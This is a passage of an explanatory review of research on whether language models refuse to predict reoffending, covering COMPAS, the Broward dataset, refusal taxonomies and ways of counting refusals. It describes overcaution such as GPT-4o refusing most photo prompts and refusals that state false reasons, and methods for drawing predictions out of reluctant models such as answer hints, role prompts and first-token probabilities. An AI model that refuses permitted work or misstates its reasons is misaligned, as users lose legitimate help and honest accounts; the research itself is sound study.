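# Whether language models refuse to predict reoffending and other sensitive outcomes, and how the wording of the question matters

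## Predicting reoffending, and why anyone asks a language model to do it

Recidivism means committing another crime after an earlier one. Many criminal justice decisions depend on a guess about whether someone will reoffend, including whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, how long a sentence runs, and when a prisoner gets parole. Officials have long made that guess alone or with a statistical checklist. Researchers have now also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make it. Sometimes the model answers yes or no. Other times it declines because such a prediction would be unfair, replies that nobody could know, or gives these warnings and then predicts anyway. A "non-answer" is any reply that leaves out the requested prediction, whatever the reason.

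Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) note in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that small changes to a prompt (the text a user gives a language model) can change the output significantly. Reordering the worked examples in a prompt can alone shift performance by double-digit percentage points. Any count of refusals therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

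### Risk scores and COMPAS

A risk score is a number meant to rank people by how likely they are to reoffend. Most tools that produce one are checklists, where somebody enters facts about the defendant and a formula turns them into a score. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulating such tools, judges and parole boards have increasingly relied on them over the past decade, and the tool COMPAS has drawn the most criticism.

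COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product with a proprietary formula, made by Northpointe and now owned by Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that its input comes from 137 questions defendants are asked after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The output is a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Courts and agencies had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

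Outsiders can study COMPAS mainly because of one public dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica built for its 2016 investigation of the tool in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Through a public-records request, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial, since Broward uses COMPAS mostly to decide on pretrial release. They then looked up each person's criminal record, before and after the score, in court records running to April 1, 2016. Dropping people with less than two years of follow-up left 7,214 defendants.

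For each defendant, the file lists age, sex, race, the current charge, earlier convictions, juvenile record, the COMPAS scores and any new arrest within two years. About half of the defendants (3,696) are Black and about a third (2,454) are white. The base rate (the share of people for whom the outcome occurs) is 45%, as 3,251 defendants had a new arrest.

ProPublica's best-known finding was that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The argument over that result has gone on for a decade and made the Broward file a standard research dataset, which is how it came to be used with language models.

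### Dressel and Farid's question

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published an experiment in *Science Advances* that compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people with no particular training. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward file and recruited 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 short descriptions, so 20 people judged each defendant. Another 400 people did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description.

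The very short descriptions gave the defendant's sex and age, the current charge and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, the number of earlier convictions, and any juvenile charges. A made-up but typical example is a 31-year-old man charged with grand theft, a felony, who has two earlier convictions and no juvenile charges. Participants then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this person will commit another crime within 2 ..."

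After every answer, the participants saw whether that answer was right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1 for the task and another $5 if they finished above 65% accuracy. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who research risk assessment, object to this design in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018). They argue that real case files are full of irrelevant and prejudicial detail, and that judges rarely find out how their decisions turned out. The experiment in effect trained its lay participants by reducing the descriptions to known risk factors and correcting every answer. This is a fair objection to the main finding, that lay people came close to COMPAS in accuracy. It matters less for later work, because researchers who gave the task to language models mostly wanted the short description and the plain question.

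The experiment gave participants no way to decline a question. Someone who thought the question improper could presumably only abandon the job. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reran the experiment with a 30-point probability scale in place of yes and no, but they left 50% off the scale so that every reply would count for one side or the other. The human results used as a comparison for language models therefore contain no refusals.

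### Arrest as the answer key

Dressel and Farid asked about crime but scored the answers against arrest records. ProPublica counted someone as a recidivist if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years, even without a conviction. It left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, and arrests for missing a court date. Its count therefore missed people who reoffended without getting caught and included people booked on charges that prosecutors later dropped.

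Such errors probably do not fall evenly on everyone; if they did, they would mostly add noise. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's caveat that police arrest Black people for drug offenses at nearly four times the rate for white people, and a gap in arrests need not match the gap in offending. This matters to the dispute over ProPublica's finding. Defenders of COMPAS say, roughly, that a given score goes with the same chance of rearrest in both groups. If that is true and the groups' overall arrest rates differ, then the shares of people wrongly rated as high or low risk must mathematically differ too. This argument defends the formula, but it does not settle whether arrest rates are a fair measure. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) argues that much of the research on fair algorithms neglects such problems in the underlying data.

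The file also has more mundane faults. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found 3.75% wrongly matched in a random check of 400 cases. The court records come from a single county, so they miss new cases filed elsewhere. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a data-processing mistake in the two-year files, which is a reason to treat the 45% base rate with some caution.

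Other agencies and researchers define reoffending in other ways. South Dakota's Correctional Rehabilitation Task Force uses a statistic for return to prison within three years. Lin and colleagues used rearrest in three of their datasets and reincarceration in the fourth. Among the same 1,000 Broward defendants, 48% had a new arrest of any kind and 11% were arrested for a violent crime. A model is therefore correct to reply that the answer depends on what counts as reoffending, though it may also be avoiding the question.

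### Base models and chat models

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave Dressel and Farid's task to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. They kept the description and the question, and added a request to answer "yes" or "no". They gave no worked examples or feedback. They also needed a third category, which the human experiment had not, for replies in which the model refused.

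Developers build these models from a base model, which they train only to continue text. Given the beginning of a passage, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If a researcher gives it the description of a defendant, then the question, then "Answer:", it assigns some probability to "yes", some to "no" and the rest to other continuations. The researcher can read those probabilities directly or let the model generate text. A base model can produce a refusal because its training text contains refusals, but developers haven't trained it to favor them.

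A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further. They first show it examples of instructions paired with good replies, then adjust it towards the replies that human raters, or models used in their place, rate higher. All three models that Mallari and colleagues tested are chat models, and all are now old. The team picked Mistral NeMo partly because it has no moderation mechanisms, so that they could see how safety guardrails affect bias.

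Models learn to refuse through this same training. The examples include requests that the developer wants the model to turn down, each paired with a refusal, and raters mark down replies that comply. Over many rounds, the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation for requests of that sort. This tendency spreads to similar requests, so a question about a defendant's future may trigger a refusal even if no such question was in the training set. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what the model could have predicted, since the model may still lean clearly towards "yes" or "no" if someone gets it to choose.

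### What the prediction is for

People ask language models about reoffending for different purposes, and a non-answer that is appropriate in one setting can mean missing data in another.

The most obvious reason to ask a language model for such a prediction is to help decide about a real person. Mallari and colleagues note that companies that provide language models restrict their use for risk scoring and other high-stakes decisions, but people use them as aids in such decisions anyway. Kapoor and colleagues group criminal risk prediction with the forecasting of court rulings, as legal tasks that concern the future. They contrast these with tasks such as sorting legal requests by area of law, where a checker can see the right answer and the model has all the relevant facts. Whether a defendant reoffends is known only two years later, if at all, and most of what will determine it is missing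 from the file. If the model doesn't answer, the decision goes back to the official who asked. That may well be the best outcome, and Mallari and colleagues conclude from their own results that current models are the wrong tools for this job. But the official still has to decide, perhaps on a hunch, and a model that declines for some defendants and answers for others has already treated them differently.

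Michigan offers a recent example of prediction in practice, although its tool predicts violence rather than reoffending. On December 1, 2026, the state's Department of Corrections began piloting a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels at selected men's prisons, as Daily Press reported in *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026). The level determines how freely a prisoner moves, how closely staff supervise him and which activities he can join. The department developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit, and expects it to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, according to Mathews (2026) in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The pilot has yet to test that figure. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the department has not explained how it arrived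 at the figure, what information goes into the assessments or whether staff can override them. Recidiviz describes its wider platform as using AI, but the department has not described this tool that way, and nothing made public suggests that a chat model makes the predictions. If the tool is a conventional scoring formula, refusal would not arise, because a formula returns a number for anyone whose data are complete.

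Other researchers want to learn what the model has absorbed about people like the defendant, rather than to forecast what he will do. They usually change one detail, such as race, hold the rest of the description fixed and compare the answers. Mallari and colleagues largely share this aim and call their study a probe rather than a benchmark for models to compete on. They found that all three models predicted reoffending more often than it occurred (the base rate in their sample was 47.6%) and that the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. Comparing answers across groups depends less on the arrest records, because it doesn't require knowing which answers were correct. Non-answers are harder to handle, because they hide the leaning that the researcher set out to measure but are also part of the model's behavior. If refusals cluster on one group, that is itself a finding about bias, and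 a researcher who discards the refusals would miss it.

Researchers might also use a language model in place of 400 paid human participants. Mallari and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that the models' decisions resembled those of the human participants much more than those of COMPAS. Or researchers might want a risk score, which gives each defendant a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% chance go on to reoffend. Mallari and colleagues cite work by Cruz and others that found language models' risk scores to be poorly calibrated. Missing answers are a problem for both uses. The human participants gave a yes or no for every defendant, so a model that skips 300 of the 1,000 has not imitated them, and its results on the other 700 may overstate its accuracy if it skipped the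 hard cases. Similarly, a probation office that wants to supervise the riskiest tenth of its caseload cannot rank people who have no score.

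## The kinds of non-answer and how researchers tell them apart

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model whether a 31-year-old man charged with grand theft, with two earlier convictions, will commit another crime within two years. A plain answer gives the prediction and little else. A hedged answer starts with a sentence or two that read like a refusal, then gives a prediction. Everything else is a non-answer, and non-answers differ mainly in their stated reason. In an ethical refusal, the reason is that the prediction would be wrong, unfair or harmful. In a statement of impossibility, the reason is that the outcome can't be predicted, either at all or from these facts. An appeal to company policy cites the developer's rules, as in "my guidelines don't allow this". A bare refusal gives no reason. Blank output is an empty reply or an error code from the developer's server.

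Statements of impossibility fall into three types. "Nobody can predict this" is a claim about the world. If it is true, it applies to judges and to COMPAS as much as to the model, and researchers can test it against the record of existing tools. "These facts are not enough" is a claim about the description, and more facts might make a prediction possible. "As a language model, I can't" is a claim about the model alone, and researchers can test it by getting the model to answer and then scoring its answers.

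*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinctions. It sorts thousands of refusals from public training data and chat logs into 16 categories, some for things a model should not do and some for things it cannot do. "Unknown Information" covers what is generally unknown, including whether a future event will happen. "Missing Context" covers requests that lack a needed fact, and "Skills" covers abilities the model lacks.

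All these labels are based on the stated reason, which may not be what caused the refusal. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chat models to repeat Wikipedia articles. In the first run GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, and 103 of those refusals cited the length of the text. When the team later cut the long articles and reran the test, some articles were still refused as too long, although OpenAI's models had repeated many longer texts. Other refusals cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's license allows copying. So when a model declines to predict reoffending and says it is unpredictable, that uncertainty may not be why it declined.

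### Six invented replies

The replies in this table are invented. Each responds to the question about the man charged with grand theft.

| Invented reply | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| "No. Two earlier convictions is a short record." | Plain answer |
| "Nobody should be judged on a few facts, and it's important to treat people as individuals. That said, he probably will." | Hedged answer |
| "I won't do that. Treating a man as a future criminal is unfair to him." | Ethical refusal |
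| "It's impossible to know what anyone will do over the next two years." | Statement of impossibility: nobody can predict this |
| "His age, charge and record aren't enough. Does he have a job and somewhere to live?" | Statement of impossibility: these facts are not enough |
| "I can't predict this. A few facts tell you very little, and a wrong guess could cost him his freedom." | Mixed: impossibility and ethics |

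Two careful coders could easily disagree about the mixed reply. One might code it as impossibility because that reason comes first, and the other as ethics because the man's freedom seems weightier. To settle such cases, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells coders to find the refusing phrase (here "I can't predict this") and code the reason closest to it. Under this rule, the mixed reply counts as a claim of inability. It would count as an ethical refusal if the two reasons were reversed. The rule gets coders to agree, but it can't show which reason mattered more.

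Another solution is to allow several labels for one reply. Von Recum and colleagues do this because they concluded that no sensible set of categories could be mutually exclusive. However, their scheme has no obvious category for the objection that a prediction of reoffending would be unfair to the defendant. They considered a category for ethical considerations but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others. The remaining "should not" categories cover developer instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and sexual or offensive content.

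A reply that says only "I can't predict this" is even harder to classify, because it may be a refusal or a literal report of inability. When someone asks for malware, by contrast, "I can't" plainly means "I won't". Under Li and colleagues' codebook, "I can't predict this" is a bare refusal because it gives no further reason, but a coder who reads "can't" literally would call it a statement of impossibility.

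Coders could also disagree about whether a reply contains a prediction. "Men with records like his are often rearrested" is a forecast about a group, which a lenient coder would count as a hedged yes for this man and a strict one would count as avoiding the question. The reply that asks about his job and housing might be a non-answer or the start of an answer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a 2026 paper on what goes on inside models, gives replies that only ask for clarification their own label, "ambiguous".

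### Reasons for refusing harmful requests

Li and colleagues counted the reasons models gave on a larger scale. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, and 68 from a large public log of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, had marked all 200 prompts as unsafe, and they covered all 14 of its harm categories, from violent crime to defamation. The team gave each prompt to 16 models from six families, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model, and collected 3,200 replies.

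The coding has three layers. The first records whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all. Coders judge this by what the reply delivers, so a reply that opens with "I can't help" and then does the job counts as compliance. The second layer, for non-compliant replies only, records the reason given: ethics, policy, lack of capacity, or none. A refusal is coded as policy if it appeals to outside rules and as ethics if it appeals to the wrongness of the act. The third layer records how the model phrases the refusal, including whether it apologizes, criticizes the request or offers something else.

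Two authors independently coded 100 replies and agreed on every action and, for the 77 non-compliant replies, on every reason. The team then used GPT-5.5 to code the whole set. On the same 100 replies, its codes matched the human codes for 95% of actions and 93.5% of reasons.

The models complied 21% of the time (17% fully, 4% partly) and wrote a non-compliant reply 77% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, about 2% of the total, the provider's filter blocked the request and the user would have seen no text from the model. These blocks were concentrated in a few services. Filters blocked 19 of 200 requests each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, but none for the Llama and Qwen models.

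Among the 2,461 non-compliant replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited lack of capacity. These shares varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, mostly repeating one stock sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy in 21% of its refusals.

These shares cannot be applied to predictions about people, because the prompts were requests that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. Models have much more reason to object to such requests on moral grounds than on factual ones. For example, a model asked for malware cannot credibly reply that malware is impossible to write. A model asked about a defendant's future could object on either ground, so the 1% share for claims of inability is probably far too low there. Non-compliance also varied by subject within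 the study, from 95% for violent crimes to 47% for specialized advice.

The codebook would also miss much of what matters about reoffending. "Nobody can predict this", if it fits any category, falls under lack of capacity, along with "I lack the data" and "I have no feelings". Hedged answers count as compliance, and since the later layers cover only non-compliance, the warnings in those answers go unrecorded. The reasons for non-compliance can be hard to tell apart. In one of the team's own worked examples, an old Claude model was asked why the president was so stupid. It replied that it had no view on a person's intelligence and that "it would be inappropriate for me to make claims about any individual". The team coded this as lack of capacity, though a reader could fairly call the reason ethical.

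Von Recum and colleagues got much less agreement from their coders. Four people labeled the same 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. In 10%, they used four or more categories between them. The team deliberately picked unusual refusals, so agreement was lower than it would be on everyday ones. They also used 16 categories, compared with Li and colleagues' four reasons, had no tie-breaking rule for mixed reasons, and included many refusals that gave no reason. Replies about reoffending mix concerns about fairness and uncertainty, so they might well be closer in difficulty to these refusals than to Li and colleagues'.

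### Not knowing and not being willing

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines two behaviors that look alike. Safety refusal is declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even when the model could comply. Epistemic abstention is declining because there is no sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for example because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. Statements that a prediction is impossible belong with abstention. Refusing on ethical grounds to predict reoffending is closer to safety refusal, although the question may be legitimate.

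In the paper, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, separately marks whether each reply expresses abstention and whether it attempts an answer. A plain answer attempts without abstaining, an uncertain hedged answer does both, and a statement of impossibility abstains without attempting. Ethical, policy and bare refusals do neither, because under the judge's instructions "I can't help with that" counts as abstention only if the reply also expresses uncertainty or a similar reason.

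Separating the two questions can change a result substantially. The team altered models' internal activity to make them abstain more, then tested them on questions they had previously answered. Judged by the first question alone, one model, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of replies. But it abstained and gave no answer in only 28%. In most of the others, it rejected the question's premise but still answered. Reporting only the 88% would greatly overstate how many answers were missing.

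For reoffending, the scheme would need a third question, about moral objections. Without it, a prediction whose only warnings are about fairness would be counted as having no warnings, and ethical refusals would be grouped with refusals that give no reason. The scheme would also need a different filter for garbled output, because the team's filter rejects anything under five characters, which would include "Yes." and "No." as answers to a yes-or-no question.

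To check the judge, people labeled 200 replies without seeing its labels. They agreed with it on abstention in 89% of cases. Two coders would agree fairly often just by guessing, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judge and the people each found abstention in a little under half of the replies, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is (0.89 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.78. The judge mislabeled some direct answers as abstentions and missed some rejections of a premise.

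The paper's main finding is that models' internal signals for abstention and refusal are distinct but linked, so weakening the abstention signal also made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Phrase matching

Calculating a refusal rate means sorting thousands of replies, and few teams read them all. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, lists three common methods: searching for key phrases, training a classifier, and asking another model to judge. Studies with multiple-choice questions often use a fourth method, which relies on the model's probabilities instead of a written reply.

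Phrase matching is the simplest method. A program converts the reply to lowercase and counts it as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, so the results depend on the list. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious retraining, searches the whole reply for "cannot", "can not", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which studies unnecessary refusals, checks only the start of the reply, and its list includes "no,", "no." and "it's impossible". The next table applies both lists to the six invented replies.

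| Invented reply | Correct result | List in *SLDR* | List in *No for Some, Yes for Others* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain "No" | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| Hedged answer | Answer | Refusal | Answer |
| Ethical refusal | Non-answer | Answer | Answer |
| "It's impossible to know" | Non-answer | Answer | Refusal |
| "Aren't enough" | Non-answer | Answer | Answer |
| Mixed reasons | Non-answer | Refusal | Refusal |

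The correct total is four non-answers. One list counts two and the other three, and each count includes one reply that is actually an answer. The lists agree on a refusal only for the mixed reply. Neither team built its list for questions like this, so the table doesn't undermine their results, but it does show the risk of borrowing a list. Counting "No." as a refusal would do the most damage, because it would discard predictions that the man won't reoffend, and the remaining answers would overstate how often the model predicts reoffending.

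Other lists can also misclassify answers. The one in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) contains "I don't", which would wrongly flag "I don't think he will reoffend" as a refusal, though people also reviewed the replies. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) uses patterns to extract yes or no from answers to moral dilemmas. The patterns make an exception for "no easy answer" but not for "no way to know", so they would count the latter as a prediction that the defendant won't reoffend.

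*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured such errors by comparing a widely used list of 31 phrases with human coding of 200 real replies about biological hazards, drawn from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it found only 56% of all refusals, mostly missing those in indirect language. Lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer, so a search for "sorry" would miss almost all of the newer refusals.

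Dai and colleagues dealt with some of this by reading each model's first batch of replies and building a separate list for each. They also counted error codes as refusals, which a text search would miss. They left out replies that failed to do the task without openly declining, so their refusal rates don't cover all non-answers.

### Trained classifiers

Researchers can also train a classifier to reproduce the labels that people gave a sample of replies. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) did this with ChatGPT's replies, and its best classifier was right 96.5% of the time. A simpler one, which was right 90.6% of the time, relied heavily on "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". The phrase lists contain the same words, so this classifier could also misclassify a hedged answer full of them as a refusal.

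Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, trained a classifier to sort replies to opinion surveys into the answer options, with refusal as one of them. On replies held back from training, the classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for phrase matching. Training on just 80 labeled replies was enough to reach 96%. But the held-back replies came from the same models and survey as the training replies, so a researcher studying reoffending would have to label some replies about reoffending.

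People decide how such a classifier treats hedged answers and statements of impossibility when they label the sample. If their only labels are "refusal" and "compliance", they have to put each borderline reply under one or the other, and high accuracy then shows only that the classifier reproduces their choices. Identifying why a model refused is much harder. The better of von Recum and colleagues' two classifiers matched the category chosen by most of the human coders only 52% of the time.

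### A second model as judge

A judge model receives the reply, and often the question, with written instructions on what counts as a refusal. Unlike a phrase list, it can take the meaning of the reply into account. *sudoLLM* (2025) switched to a judge because a search for "sorry" flagged as refusals replies that gave medical advice after sentences such as "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling".

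A judge's errors depend on its instructions. The judge in *sudoLLM* must answer "not a refusal" if the model made any attempt to answer, so hedged answers count as answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a partial refusal category for replies that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical remarks, which suits hedged answers well. However, a phrase filter first removes about 72% of replies as full refusals, so a hedged answer containing one of the filter's phrases would never reach the judge.

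*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit or write posts, and its judge also counts empty or garbled output as refusal. The judge classifies each reply twice, with some randomness, and the reply counts as a refusal if either verdict is yes. This raises the count for borderline replies. If a hedged answer has a 30% chance of being classified as a refusal each time, and the two verdicts are independent, it has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) of being counted as one.

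Judge models are less accurate at identifying the reason for a non-answer, at least when they have many categories to choose from. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, the best language model matched the human majority 52% of the time, no better than their own small classifier. Newer models would probably do better, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.5% in a test by Li and colleagues that used four categories and a rule for mixed reasons. A judge model can also fail to code some replies. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, the provider's filter blocked 5 of the 100 test cases. Descriptions of defendants are much milder than those prompts, but a careful study would still report how many replies its judge left uncoded.

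### First-token probabilities

A researcher can also skip the written reply, compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token (a word or piece of a word), and take the higher one as the model's answer. This always yields an answer, even when the model would usually refuse. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 2%, "No" 1% and "I" 90%, where "I" would lead to "I can't make that prediction", the method records the answer as "Yes".

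Wang and colleagues compared this method with written replies for six older chat models on 414 survey questions about public issues, with "Refused" among the options. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the most probable option still differed from the written reply in up to 66% of cases, partly because the model so often refused in writing. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figure was as low as 13%. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found the first token unreliable, especially on sensitive topics, and recommends reading the written answer unless the researcher knows that the two match.

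On yes-or-no questions, measuring the probability of the first token can also mistake a statement of impossibility for a prediction. "No one can know that" begins with "No", so some of the probability of "No" may come from non-answers rather than predictions that the person won't reoffend. Hedged answers give their prediction at the end, so it can't be read from the first token.

The first token can also serve as a rough detector of refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) asked two small models questions about hazardous knowledge. Most refusals began with "I" (or, for one model, "As"), and almost no compliant answers did. A researcher can therefore estimate the chance of refusal from the probability of a single token. This method would need to be checked again for questions about reoffending, because a prediction ("I think he will") and a refusal ("I can't say") can begin with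 the same token.

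## How often models decline to predict reoffending

Only one published study appears to have counted how often language models decline to predict reoffending. The models it tested, which date from 2024, rarely refused in most conditions but refused most of the time in one condition. Other researchers have given models the same task or a similar one, often with a method that cannot record a refusal.

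### Base models in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers wanted to show that large models can have abilities nobody planned or tested for. They chose recidivism because they thought language models should not predict it at all, so a model's ability to do so would be a clear example of an unwelcome surprise.

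The team tested models of increasing size, up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used Dressel and Farid's description and question, and put 50 solved cases, drawn at random from the Broward file, before each new defendant's description. They then took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to 1.

Larger models were more accurate. The largest was right for 63% of defendants, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Stating the defendant's race made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed which defendants the models got wrong. Among people with no new arrest, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description omitted race, and 2.21 times as often when it included race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

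These results can't show refusals, because the rescaling discards any probability the model gave to replies other than yes or no. That probability was probably small, since 50 examples that end in yes or no make a model likely to answer the same way. The recidivism experiment also used base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to decline. Anthropic already had an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model, and when the team asked it in one exchange to say something offensive, it instead listed offenses by other AI systems. But the experiment didn't test that assistant, so the results don't show how often it would have declined.

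### Three chat models in 2024

Mallari and colleagues did count refusals. They gave the task to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and the much smaller Mistral NeMo (12 billion parameters), using the same 1,000 defendants whose descriptions Dressel and Farid had shown to people. Each prompt described the defendant and briefly explained the charge, then asked Dressel and Farid's question and requested a "yes" or "no".

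The team followed the question with what it calls an answer hint, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply as though the model had written it. The hint refers to the information provided and continues, "if I had to choose between 'yes' and 'no' my answer would be", so the natural next word is a prediction. The phrase "if I had to choose" may also make it easier for a reluctant model to answer, since it presents the prediction as forced. Even so, several of the published replies start afresh instead of completing the sentence and argue for a few paragraphs before they reach a yes or no, and some never reach one.

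The team ran every experiment three times and averaged the results. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token each time, so the three runs were nearly identical. Llama's results on the basic question did not vary at all. The small spread between runs is therefore weak evidence of how much rewording the question would change the refusal rate.

The researchers also ran every test with and without the defendant's race, and tried several additions to the basic prompt. One included the COMPAS score. Another included the answers of the 20 people who had judged the same defendant, and described those people as expert judges. A third added a photo, and the last was an instruction to ignore race, sex, age and other protected traits.

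On the basic question, the models' accuracy was on average less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS. Their answers matched the human participants' majority answer for 83% to 87% of defendants, depending on the model and the racial group, and matched COMPAS's for 60% to 67%.

The agreement with people also limits how often the models can have refused, because a refusal matches neither a yes nor a no. If the team included refusals when calculating agreement, as their description suggests, no model can have refused more than 17% of the time on the basic question. The real figure must be well below that, because models and people also disagreed about some defendants.

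### How the team counted refusals

Mallari and colleagues first tried to detect refusals with an existing list of refusal phrases. The list wrongly flagged many answers as refusals, because responses often contained an objection to the request followed by an answer. So they wrote a program that checks for an answer before checking for a refusal.

The program first removes punctuation and any "yes" or "no" that isn't an answer, as in "yes or no" or "there are no". It then searches for phrases that state a prediction, such as "would be yes" or "leaning towards no". If it finds one, it records the prediction and stops. Otherwise it searches for 19 refusal phrases, including "I cannot", "it is not ethical" and "as an AI". If it finds none of those, it takes the first "yes" or "no" in the reply. If the reply contains neither word, the program counts it as a refusal.

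This works much better on the six invented replies about the man charged with grand theft than the two phrase lists did. It catches all four non-answers and classifies the plain "No" correctly. It fails only on the hedged answer, which ends with "he probably will" and never uses the word "yes". That failure would be rarer in the actual study, where the prompt required a yes or no.

A statement that prediction is impossible could still be miscounted. The list of phrases that commit to an answer includes "is no", so "there is no way to predict this" would count as a prediction that the defendant won't reoffend, unless the cleaning step removes it first. The team published only a sketch of that step, but they checked the results by hand and found them nearly perfect for all three models, so such errors were probably few.

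The larger limitation is that the program labels every non-answer "Refuse", whether it is an ethical refusal, a statement that prediction is impossible or an empty reply. Mistral NeMo declined by producing blank text of varying length. The study's refusal rate is therefore the share of replies that gave no answer, for whatever reason.

### When refusals became more common

Refusals were rare in most of the text-only setups. The team's chart of refusal rates leaves out every setup at or below 0.1% (one defendant in 1,000) and uses a logarithmic scale to fit in the rest. Stating the defendant's race raised the rate by about 1%, which presumably means one percentage point, or ten more refusals per 1,000 defendants.

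Telling the model to ignore protected traits also raised the refusal rate. The wording came from earlier work on discrimination in Claude's decisions. It says that taking any protected characteristic into account is illegal and would cause legal trouble for the user, and asks the model to imagine the profile without those characteristics. This could lead to more refusals for at least two reasons. The talk of illegality may make the whole request look dangerous. The instruction also rules out age and sex, which leaves the model with only the charge and the criminal record to go on.

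The same instruction also changed the predictions, but not consistently. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama predicted reoffending so much less often that its accuracy fell in almost every setup. Refusals could explain part of that fall, since a refusal does not count as a yes.

Refusal rates were higher for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants, and more setups had a high rate for those two groups. This is the most troubling result in the study, but it is hard to know how reliable it is. Black and white defendants make up about 85% of the Broward file, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain no more than about 150 Hispanic defendants, and a single refusal would change that group's rate by at least two-thirds of a percentage point. The groups also differ in their charges and records, so a model might refuse more often for Black defendants because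 the prompt names their race or because their descriptions more often contain something else that triggers a refusal. Comparing refusals for the same description with only the race changed would separate these explanations, which running each defendant with and without his true race does not fully do.

Photos led to by far the most refusals. The team tested them on GPT-4o and Llama, since Mistral NeMo can't process images. The photos showed volunteers from a research database, whom an earlier study had matched to the defendants by demographic traits, so they gave no information about the defendants themselves. GPT-4o refused "a vast majority of the time". The team then added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model that it was a judge who decides how likely a person is to reoffend. This produced enough answers to report results.

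Adding a photo changed the models' predictions, and a placeholder image showing neither race nor sex had much the same effect as a face. The team concluded that the mere presence of an image was influencing the models. But the judge instruction appeared in every prompt with an image and in no others, so it could explain some or all of the change.

In the study, how often GPT-4o declined depended heavily on the prompt. It rarely declined when given a short text description, an instruction to say yes or no, and a hint that starts the reply, but it declined most of the time when the prompt for the same defendant included an irrelevant photo and assigned no role. Few people would write the hint, so neither rate is much of a guide to what an ordinary user would have seen.

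### The reasons in the published replies

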